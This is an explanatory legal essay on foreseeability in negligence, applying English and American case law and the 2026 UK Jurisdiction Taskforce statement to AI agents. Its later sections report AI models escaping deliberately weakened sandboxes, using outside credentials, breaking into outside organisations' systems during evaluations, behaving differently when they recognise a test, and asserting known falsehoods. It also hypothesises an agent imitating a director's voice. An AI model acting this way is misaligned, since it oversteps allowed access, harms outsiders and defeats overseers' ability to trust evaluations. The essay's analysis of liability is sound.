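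The modern test comes from *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), which the Privy Council, a court in London, decided on appeal from Australia. Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship. In October 1951 the ship's charterers carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf where a repair firm was welding. The firm's manager stopped the work, made enquiries and decided it was safe to go on. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

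The trial judge found that the charterers did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn on water. The repair firm had unintentionally helped to prove this by arguing that the liquid must have been petrol because it caught fire.

The oil had also clogged the firm's slipways, a foreseeable result of a spill. Under *Polemis*, that would have been enough to make the charterers liable for the fire too. The Privy Council rejected *Polemis* and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". One of its arguments was that if two neighbours suffered the same unforeseeable loss, and only one also suffered minor foreseeable damage, the old rule would let that neighbour recover the whole loss and the other nothing, which is hard to defend. The firm's negligence claim for the fire therefore failed.

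A clogged slipway and a burnt wharf are clearly different kinds of damage. Judges have had more trouble when the claimant suffers the expected injury in an unexpected way, as in the House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break, leaving an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, came to explore. The younger boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where some of the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. He fell in and was severely burned.

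The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason. The House of Lords allowed it. Lord Reid reasoned that a boy who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, that this boy's injuries were mainly burns, and that a defendant must pay even if the injury is far worse than anyone expected. The lamp was a known source of danger, and the unforeseeable way it caused the accident was no defence. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". It would allow a boy who spilled a burning lamp over himself to claim compensation, but not a boy whose lamp blew up in his face.

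Lord Reid accepted that a careless person is sometimes not liable even when the harm is just what one would fear from their carelessness. If someone carelessly lets children stand near a tea urn, and the ceiling falls in and knocks the urn over, scalding them, that person is not liable because the ceiling caused the scalding, not the carelessness.

Nine months later, the Court of Appeal ruled against another claimant with an unexpected burn, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (decided 1963, reported 1964). The case concerned a factory that heated metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. A workman accidentally knocked a loose asbestos cement cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted over the people nearby, including Doughty, who had come in with a message for the foreman.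 Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years. Only experiments after the accident showed that above 500°C the material produces water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes* to argue that the eruption was only a variant of a danger everyone knew about, that an object falling into the bath might splash somebody and burn him. All three judges disagreed. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, called the argument "quite unrealistic", because the eruption came from a chemical change under the surface, not from an object hitting the liquid, as a splash does.

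These two decisions are hard to reconcile if the kind of harm is burning, since that describes both injuries. The Court of Appeal described the harm partly by how it came about, which was supposed not to matter. What people knew probably explains the difference better. Everyone knows that a paraffin lamp can hurt a child, but nobody knew that this cover could hurt anyone by sinking. Lord Justice Diplock also pointed out that a splash could reach only about a foot from the bath, whereas an eruption could injure people over a wide area. A factory that guarded against splashes would have had no reason to move Doughty.

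*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells an American case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable even though the rat had acted on its own. An explosion is what one should expect from using gasoline near a flame, and the company did not have to foresee the rat's part in it.

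On this approach, the client with the missing tax records has a good case on foreseeability. The permission to delete files is the known source of danger, as the lamp was, and lost data is the obvious risk. But if one of the deleted files had kept the building's sprinklers switched off without anybody knowing, and the shop downstairs flooded as a result, the shopkeeper's claim would be closer to *Doughty* or *The Wagon Mound* and would probably fail.

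### The Taskforce's test for autonomous acts

Few claims about AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers have paid close attention to a statement the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics led by a leading judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind any court.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes a fairly strict passage on harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for such harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

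This test is about kinds of *act*, while the remoteness cases are about kinds of *harm*. The difference seems to arise because the Taskforce was asking whether something had broken the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a criminal stabs someone, the knife's manufacturer is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain. As Freshfields explain, an AI system's autonomous act is closer to a human decision than most causes are, but there may be no other person to hold responsible for it. The Taskforce concludes that such an act will probably not break the chain unless it was of an unforeseeable kind. An act of that kind would be like Lord Reid's falling ceiling, which relieved the defendant of liability even though scalding was foreseeable.

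A summary can easily lose the distinction between an unforeseeable kind of act and an unforeseeable kind of harm. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, describes the exception as one for unforeseeable harms, although Whittaker belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted. An agent told to cut a company's phone bill might get a refund by imitating a director's voice. A court might find that voice imitation was an unforeseeable kind of act for a billing agent, even though the phone company's loss of money was a foreseeable kind of harm. The company using the agent might then escape liability on the Taskforce's wording but not on Whittaker's. It seems safest to ask separately whether the kind of act was foreseeable and whether the kind of harm was.

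The word "kind" causes the same trouble here as in the cases about burns. It may be unforeseeable that a billing agent would imitate a voice, but it is much easier to foresee that it would use dishonest means to reach a target.

Law firms have interpreted the statement about very autonomous systems differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both could be right, because greater autonomy has two effects. Fewer human decisions separate the developer from the harm, so there is less reason to hold anyone else liable. But the system might also do a wider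 range of things, which makes it harder to prove that a given kind of act was foreseeable. A court that describes acts broadly will give more weight to the first effect.

The Taskforce has more doubts about foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. It thinks the developer of such a model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. According to A&O Shearman, this is because the model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable.

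This is true of particular uses, but less so of kinds of use. A developer that advertises a model for running agents should expect customers to run agents on it, even if it has never heard of the customer or the task. The point about testing is reasonable if the customer should have done the testing, but it would be odd if a developer could benefit from its own failure to test.

### Whether AI behaviour is foreseeable

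Scholars disagree about whether AI systems' behaviour is foreseeable in law, partly because they describe the behaviour at different levels.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* argues that some AI systems fail the legal test of foreseeability. Its example is neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI, and it bases its argument on three image recognition experiments. In the first, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies using ten pictures of each, and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in the background. The system learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, so it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the second, a face recognition system made confident mistakes when people wore glasses with colourful frames. In the third, a system classified a school bus and a pyramid as ostriches after changes to the images that were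 too small for people to see. The paper concludes that some systems fail in ways that are too complex to anticipate, or impossible to anticipate for other reasons.

The experiments show that exact errors and their causes can be very surprising, but they show much less about whether the kinds of harm are. Mistaking one thing for another is the most obvious way for a recognition system to fail, and the paper accepts that this type of machine reasoning always has some probability of failure. If a burglar in odd glasses fools a face recognition lock, the cause is surprising, like the burning rat, but the householder suffers the kind of loss that anyone would expect from a lock that opens for the wrong person.

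Unexpected behaviour can also become foreseeable as people learn about it. The judges in *Doughty* excused the factory because of what people knew at the time. A factory that kept using the covers carelessly after the experiments could not have relied on that excuse. Similarly, once researchers have published a way in which image recognition fails, a developer will find it harder to call that failure unforeseeable.

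The paper's argument is stronger when it reports other writers' concern that the parts of a complex system may interact to produce new categories of harm. A new kind of harm would defeat a negligence claim even under the generous approach in *Hughes*. However, none of the three experiments is an example, because each ends in a wrong label.

Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, treats unpredictability as a matter of degree and argues that people are rarely responsible for what they cannot foresee. The main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after sixteen hours because it had begun to write racist and sexist messages and deny the Holocaust. Cofone says that Tay's behaviour was difficult to anticipate, so the law should treat its programmers differently from people who type such messages themselves, though the programmers might still be responsible in some way.

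That seems right as a comparison with deliberate abuse. But negligence wouldn't require anyone to have predicted Tay's exact words. Twitter users had taught the bot its racism, and a careful developer might well have expected some strangers to try. Cofone also doesn't think unpredictability always protects the maker. If a self-driving car drove off a cliff, Cofone would hold the manufacturer strictly liable, because the car's programmers are best placed to predict and prevent its failures. Cofone compares this to a dog owner's liability for a "highly unexpected" bite, which fits American dog-bite statutes better than the known-propensity rule.

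Two papers from 2024 argue that AI systems' behaviour is foreseeable in the sense that matters for responsibility. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) divides the risks into three groups. Damage from malfunctions is usually foreseeable. Existing rules on negligence and intentional wrongs can deal with people's misuse of a system. Alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it, are more difficult. Experts constantly warn about such failures, but it is extremely hard to predict which one will occur.

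Lior concludes that whether an AI system's unexpected behaviour counts as foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes the failure. Lior considers a general description fairer because companies know that the alignment problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. If courts demanded a specific description, companies could cite the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether, and the law would not deter them. American law allows courts to use a general description, since the Restatement (Third) of Torts leaves the matter to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

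Deterrence is a good reason to avoid very narrow descriptions, but it is not evidence of what a reasonable person would have expected. Lior also goes too far in citing the thought experiment about an AI system that destroys the world to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophic risks are foreseeable. A firm that runs a hotel-booking agent learns nothing from it about what the agent might do to guests.

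Rane reaches a similar conclusion from the burning rat. If a type of model is known to behave unexpectedly, it should not matter which strange event follows, because "erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk". Rane concludes that people should deploy such models only with reasonable precautions, if at all. Rane also cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have known better, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person.

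Both cases support a slightly narrower conclusion than Rane's. Each defendant should have expected a specific kind of harm, since the neighbour had warned about fire and gasoline near a flame can explode. Someone who expects only "erratic behaviour" has not identified a kind of harm, and so does not know whether to protect people's money, files or safety.

### Rare acts in large numbers

An AI system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable overall. Suppose an agent can go wrong in 5,000 harmful ways, but at most one per task. Each harmful act has a 1 in 50 million chance of occurring in any given task, and the deployer runs 2 million tasks. Any particular harmful act then has at most a 4% chance of ever occurring, but the deployer should expect about 200 harmful acts in total.

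One of these acts might be sending a particular employee's salary details to a particular customer. The expected number of times this will happen is 2 million divided by 50 million, or 0.04, so there is about a 4% chance that it will happen at all. A deployer who says beforehand that the agent will probably never do this is right, and could truthfully say the same about each of the other 4,999 acts.

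The chance that a task ends in *some* harmful act is 5,000 times as great, or 1 in 10,000. Over 2 million tasks, the deployer should expect about 200 harmful acts. If the tasks are independent, the chance of none is practically zero. Copies of the same model might share a fault, which would make harmful acts cluster. The average would still be 200, but totals far above or below it would be more likely.

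Any one of the 5,000 acts might be a bare possibility, like the injury in *Whippey v Jones*, but 200 harmful acts are more than that. Harm can also be foreseeable under a narrower description than "something harmful". If 500 of the 5,000 acts involve sending private information to the wrong person, the deployer should expect about 20 leaks. If only five involve some rarer kind of harm, there is about an 18% chance of seeing that kind at all. Foreseeability therefore decreases gradually as the description narrows.

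Causing a foreseeable harm is not always negligent. Some American courts use the *Hand formula*, named after the judge Learned Hand, to decide whether the defendant took enough care. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* states that a person is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the loss, L is its size and B is the burden of the precautions that would avoid it. Under this formula, people must take precautions when the burden is smaller than the expected loss they would prevent.

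Suppose that each harmful act costs somebody $5,000, and that a $300,000 precaution would halve the rate of such acts. The precaution would prevent about 100 of the 200 expected acts, saving about $500,000. Since that is more than the precaution costs, the deployer is negligent if it does not take it.

The result is very different for a single named act. Its expected cost is 4% of $5,000, or $200, so halving its rate is worth only $100, far less than the $300,000 the precaution costs. The same is true of each of the other 4,999 acts on the list. A deployer who considered the acts one at a time could therefore reject the precaution every time, although across all the acts it would save $200,000 more than it cost. This would be a mistake because it counts the whole cost of the precaution against each act but only that act's share of the benefit.

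The answer also depends on how many tasks the agent runs. At a fixed price of $300,000, the precaution pays for itself only above 1.2 million tasks. A small firm with 200,000 tasks should expect 20 harmful acts, and would save only $50,000 by halving that number. It might reasonably decide against that precaution and look for a cheaper one. The formula must also compare the cost with the loss that the precaution would prevent, not with the whole expected loss. If the expected loss is $1 million, a $600,000 precaution that prevents only half of it costs $100,000 more than it saves.

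The paper proposes adding the social utility of AI, U, to the formula, so that a deployer must take a precaution only when P × L > B + U. In the example, the deployer would not have to take the precaution if U were more than $200,000. This is reasonable if U means the benefits that people would lose because of the precaution, for example because it made the agent slower. But if U means all the benefits of the agent, the formula would excuse almost any carelessness with a useful system, even when the precaution would not reduce those benefits.

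Deployers might estimate the overall rate of unexpected acts from tests or early use, without knowing what most of those acts would be or how likely each one is.

### Descriptions that are too wide

A critic can object that any accident is foreseeable if described broadly enough. "Something went wrong with the computer" covers the missing tax records, but also the flooded shop. If foreseeing harm in such general terms were enough for liability, a deployer would have to pay for any harm its agent caused, and negligence would in effect become strict liability.

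The Court of Appeal thought the trial judge in *Doughty* had made this mistake. He reasoned that because some substances are well known to explode in extreme heat, the factory had to take every possible precaution to keep anything that could explode out of the bath. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the whole purpose of the bath was to put things in it. On the judge's reasoning, the factory would have to pay for any explosion, however carefully it had checked that the object was safe. Rane's argument about erratic behaviour similarly moves from what people know about AI models of certain types to the conclusion that a particular surprise was foreseeable.

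But the factory had reason to trust its cover after more than 20 years of safe use, and hardly any deployer has such a record for an agent. A deployer that knows its agent causes harm once in 10,000 tasks also knows something about that particular agent, not just about AI in general.

Under the limit Lior suggests, the harm must result from a general type of risk that a reasonable person should have taken steps to reduce. The description of the risk therefore has to match a precaution that somebody could have taken. In *Hughes*, the workmen could have left someone to guard the manhole. In *Draper v Hodder*, the owner could have kept the terriers from roaming as a pack. "Something may go wrong" is too wide because it does not match any particular precaution.

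*The Wagon Mound* shows that this reply is incomplete. The charterers could have prevented both the fire and the clogged slipways by taking more care not to spill the oil, but they were still not liable in negligence for the fire. The precaution must be one the defendant should have taken *because of* the risk of this kind of harm. A reasonable person would have avoided spilling oil to keep the slipways clear, but not to prevent a fire, because nobody thought the oil would burn on water. Similarly, the danger of burns was a reason to guard the lamps in Edinburgh, but no one had reason to fear an eruption when the cover sank.

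This version of the test fits all four cases about fire and explosion. It rules out extreme descriptions of the reason for care, but it doesn't always settle which of the sensible ones to use. Doughty's lawyer could have said that care was needed around the bath simply because molten cyanide burns people, and on that description Doughty should have won.

With AI agents, fairly broad descriptions of the risk often pass the test because many precautions work even when no one knows what the agent will do. A company can keep a backup of every file, delay each deletion by a week, or require a person to approve payments to new recipients. A backup protects against the loss of any file, so "the agent may delete something that people need" is a fair description of the risk. But a backup would not have protected the shop from the sprinklers, and no one had any reason to think about them.

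Sometimes the only precaution that would have prevented the harm is not using the agent. Rane's words "if at all" allow for this, and a court could find that deploying a system was itself negligent. But the claimant would then have to show that the foreseeable harm outweighed everything useful the agent did, which is much harder than showing that the company should have kept a backup.

### Judging from before the event

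Judges and juries consider foreseeability only after something has gone wrong. The Privy Council warned about hindsight in *The Wagon Mound*: "After the event even a fool is wise."

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked people whether a city should take, or should have taken, precautions to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group reviewed the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and 24% thought the precautions were justified. A second group reviewed parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood had damaged the property, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group judged the case after the flood with materials designed to counteract hindsight, but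 these made no significant difference.

The experiment used one story about a flood, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a case about software. But there is some reason to expect hindsight to be a problem with AI agents. An agent may leave a detailed log, and an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one line among millions that looks like a warning of the disaster, even though it might have looked like all the others beforehand.

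Hindsight can also help the defendant. Someone who knows about the burning rat may describe the accident in such detail that no one could have foreseen it. A company invites the same mistake when it tells the court exactly how its agent misread a folder name. To avoid both errors, a judge can start with what the company knew when it gave the agent access to its files, and ask what a careful person would have worried about and done at that point. With the storage agent, a careful person would very likely have worried about losing files and kept a backup.

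## What tests and past incidents show that someone knew

Anyone who lets a program delete files knows that it might delete the wrong ones. When a danger is less obvious, a claimant may need evidence that somebody had reason to expect it, and with a dog the clearest evidence is an earlier bite.

Suppose a spaniel that has always been gentle bites a postman. At common law the postman's claim may well fail, because the keeper had no reason to expect a bite. But the keeper now knows that this dog bites people, so under the known-propensity rule the next victim can recover damages without proving carelessness. Lawyers say the keeper is *on notice*. A growl or a neighbour's story can sometimes put a keeper on notice too.

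The bite gives notice only about this dog, not spaniels in general. It also gives notice only about biting, so it would not help a cyclist who rode into the dog while it slept. Only people who know about the bite are affected, so a dog-sitter who had never heard of it might not be strictly liable.

A test result or an incident report can put the people behind an AI system on notice in much the same way, often before anyone gets hurt. How much it proves depends on who learned of it, what kind of behaviour it revealed, and the conditions in which that behaviour occurred.

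### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models respect the limits of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in sandboxes that researchers have weakened on purpose, where something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

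Anthropic now runs this test before it releases a model, so it has actual knowledge of the results before any customer does. The company learns that an agent with an ordinary task may go past the limits of its environment and use what it finds there, which is much more specific than "erratic behaviour".

The lower figure still counts as notice, since a dog that bit three in every hundred visitors would have a dangerous tendency. But the researchers designed these scenarios to tempt the model, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often an agent will misbehave in a customer's office.

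O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. This finding matters to deployers as well as to the developer. A deployer who has read the results knows about the danger and a simple precaution against it, and will find it hard to explain why it did not take that precaution.

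Developers also make general statements about their models. In a May 2026 article on its engineering site, Anthropic wrote that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody had thought to write down. It also said it had seen Claude models escape a sandbox to be helpful. A company that has published this cannot easily claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable, even if nobody expected the particular path. The Henleys were in a similar position with their horses.

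A system's safeguards may also show what its designers expected, much as a muzzle suggests that somebody thought the dog might bite. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use a system's observable features to trace the fault of the people behind it, with its safety design standing in for the standard of care. Courts would have to be careful about inferring knowledge from safeguards, because a developer that lost cases over its safeguards would have a reason to build fewer.

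### Outside evaluations

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos 5's hacking ability by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute found that this caused no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, so the episode is closer to an animal growling or lunging than to one biting.

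Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs are independent. This uncertainty hardly matters to the question of notice, since even 11% would worry a careful person.

The conditions matter much more. The institute learned that this model might act against outsiders when given a hacking task and an open internet connection. Anthropic learned this next, and the public learned it when the institute published its report on 4 August. But the episode is weak evidence of how the same model would behave with its safeguards on, and even weaker evidence of how an agent that processes invoices would behave.

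Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later reran the evaluation in simulation for the institute. They found the problems especially prominent in Mythos 5, but got similar results with models from other providers. A tendency that many models share looks less like one dog's vice and more like a horse's capacity to rear. In *Welsh v Stokes*, knowing what horses in general can do was enough to make the owners liable, so an English court applying the same reasoning to AI might treat every well-informed deployer as on notice. Section 23 of the American Restatement, however, requires the tendency to be abnormal for the animal's category. As more models behave this way, it becomes easier to prove that a defendant knew about the behaviour but harder to call it abnormal.

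### Incident reports

An incident at one company can put its competitors on notice. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that Anthropic responded by searching its own records. By 30 July, Anthropic had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and it urged other developers to run similar reviews. A developer that read both disclosures and did nothing would be like a farmer who hears that foxhounds from the same kennel have attacked sheep on two farms and doesn't check his own hounds.

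Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but missed the group containing this case. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using one scan to pick out 9.2 million and Claude to review those, and found no other incident as serious.

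Between January and August, the evidence was in the company's files, but apparently nobody had read it. The company was in much the same position as a farmer whose yard camera has filmed his dog biting a visitor, but who has never watched the recording. The farmer has no actual knowledge of the bite, but he has constructive knowledge if a reasonable farmer would have watched the recording.

Anthropic could argue that it had no particular reason to look before OpenAI's disclosure, since everyone believed the test environment was offline. Even a search aimed at the problem missed the case at first. A claimant would probably do better to argue that somebody should have checked in January whether the environment was offline. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and checking the connection would have been much easier than reading the transcripts.

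The later search may affect other companies more than it affects Anthropic. Now that a company has used AI to search hundreds of millions of logs, a deployer with a few million would find it harder to argue that nobody could read them all.

What people do after learning of a risk is also evidence. After its own incident, the UK institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming them, including tighter control of internet access and monitoring of evaluations as they run. Another evaluator that now gives an agent open internet access without such controls will have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the result. The changes do not prove that the institute was careless in July, since after an accident people often take precautions that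 nobody could reasonably have expected of them beforehand.

### Complaints and internal warnings

User complaints usually reach the deployer first, and the developer may never see them. Their advantage over tests is that they come from ordinary use. If customers of a storage service report missing files, the service knows what its agent does with real folders and permissions. A single complaint proves little, because the customer may have deleted the files by mistake, but a run of similar complaints is hard to explain that way. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the agent is harmless. If only one victim in ten complains, a deployer whose agent has caused 200 harmful acts will hear of about 20.

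The Animals Act treats a keeper as knowing whatever an employee in charge of the animal knows. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from arguing that its directors never heard what its safety team knew.

Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege warnings of this kind. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the claim by the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The estate alleges that a chatbot encouraged him. Its complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's rival product, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner,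 approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

These are allegations, and even if a court accepted them, they would not show that anyone knew the chatbot might encourage suicide. An employee who asks for more time to test is worried about what the tests might find. That request supports the argument that the company should have tested more thoroughly, and so helps to establish constructive knowledge. A message from an employee who had watched the model encourage a test user to self-harm would be evidence of actual knowledge.

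Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. So in practice, test records may matter more as evidence of how carefully a developer responded to a danger than as proof that the danger was foreseeable.

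### What a good result leaves open

A dog that has met 1,000 strangers without biting any has an excellent record, but the same record is much less reassuring for an AI agent, because the agent may go on to do millions of tasks. The agent in the earlier example, which causes harm in 1 task in 10,000, has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of completing 1,000 test tasks without causing any harm. Even if it does, its deployer should still expect about 200 harmful acts over 2 million tasks.

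More testing would help with this problem, but perhaps not if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

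This makes it harder to interpret the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests. The newer model may have lost most of the tendency, or it may be better at recognising a test. Earlier results raised the same question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Training probably accounts for some of the fall, but the two percentages don't show how much.

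Passing a test protects a developer less in court than it seems to, because a developer that knows its model can recognise tests also knows that a good score may overstate how safe the model is. The developer should also look for evidence from ordinary use, just as the owner of a dog that behaves only in front of its trainer should find out what it does in the park.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, which would mean that nobody could get hurt. But its reasons were invalid, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Their advice seems right, especially since the people in the original incident were real. A model that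 wrongly concludes that its targets are simulated is dangerous even if it would have held back had it known they were real.

### Copies, versions and users

If one copy of an AI model deletes files it was told to keep, every other copy with similar instructions and permissions is likely to do the same in the same situation, whereas one spaniel's bite is very weak evidence about other spaniels. A developer that learns of one serious incident has therefore learned something about thousands or millions of agents, and can't treat the incident as isolated.

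Evidence about an AI system applies to all its copies, but the people who run those copies may never hear of it. A dog's keeper, by contrast, is usually the first to know that it bites. A florist who uses an AI agent to answer emails has probably never read the developer's safety tests, and it would be harsh to treat the florist as knowing what is in them. A bank that employs specialists to choose its AI systems is different, because a reasonable bank would read the published results. The developer can therefore have actual knowledge of a test result, the bank constructive knowledge and the florist neither.

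The law on dangerous medicines fits this arrangement better than the law on dogs, since a drug company also knows far more than the people who take its drugs. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case that Ramakrishnan cites, the court said that a manufacturer may have to give a warning or a stronger warning, or may have to keep the drug off the market if it has "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone. A similar duty would require AI developers to tell the florist some of what they know. A developer that warned nobody would then find it hard to blame a user for not knowing.

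Replacing a model can also change its tendencies in ways that no keeper can change a dog's. The new version may have lost a tendency, as the sandbox results suggest, but it may also have gained one or become worse in another respect. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noted that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Evidence about an old version still gives the developer a reason to check whether the new one behaves the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the new one does.

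Pogorelec explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. A test of Mythos is therefore good evidence about Fable's underlying tendencies but poor evidence about what Fable's users will see. When Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, so the product's name can mislead people about which model responded. A claimant would have to establish which model produced the harmful output before relying on any test.

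### The reward for not looking

Ramakrishnan argues that tort law discourages developers from investigating their models and from disclosing what they find. Bad results can damage a company's reputation even if nobody sues. In court, they can help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which American courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous.

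Test records can also help a defendant, as OpenAI's reply in the Raine case illustrates. Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can use its diligence as proof of reasonable care. He also doesn't think that developers act only out of self-interest. Anthropic published its incidents within weeks of finding them. This is only limited reassurance, because nobody outside a company can count the tests it decided not to run.

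A made-up example shows how much the rule matters. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a tendency that would cause $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A $1 million test would reveal the tendency, and removing it would cost $5 million. Testing the model and removing the tendency if it is found therefore has an expected cost of $1 million plus 20% of $5 million, or $2 million, so society is much better off if the developer does this.

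If liability requires actual knowledge, a developer that doesn't test its system pays no damages. Lord Scott made much the same complaint about novice keepers under the Animals Act. The American "reason to know" standard does little to solve this problem, because it imposes no duty to inquire.

Constructive knowledge reduces the reward for not testing, because a court might find that a reasonable developer would have run the test and make this developer pay for the harm. If testing costs $2 million and the developer would have to pay $10 million for the harm, testing is cheaper when the chance of such a finding is above 20%. The fear of creating evidence can restore some of the reward for not testing. If the developer also fears that the test records would cost it $4 million in other lawsuits and lost business, the chance has to be above 60%.

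A claimant who relies on a missing test must also prove that the test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan cites another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, who argues that this will often be difficult because AI models are opaque. The test might have found nothing, or the developer might have released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This would help a victim if the developer had skipped a standard test for the behaviour that did the damage, but less so if nobody had yet thought of the test.

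Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because a company that must pay for any harm its model causes has even more to lose from evidence that the model caused it. He gives the example of a developer that can either run a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do, or publish it for anyone to download. Publishing the model is riskier and also leaves less evidence, because if a criminal uses the downloaded version, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved.

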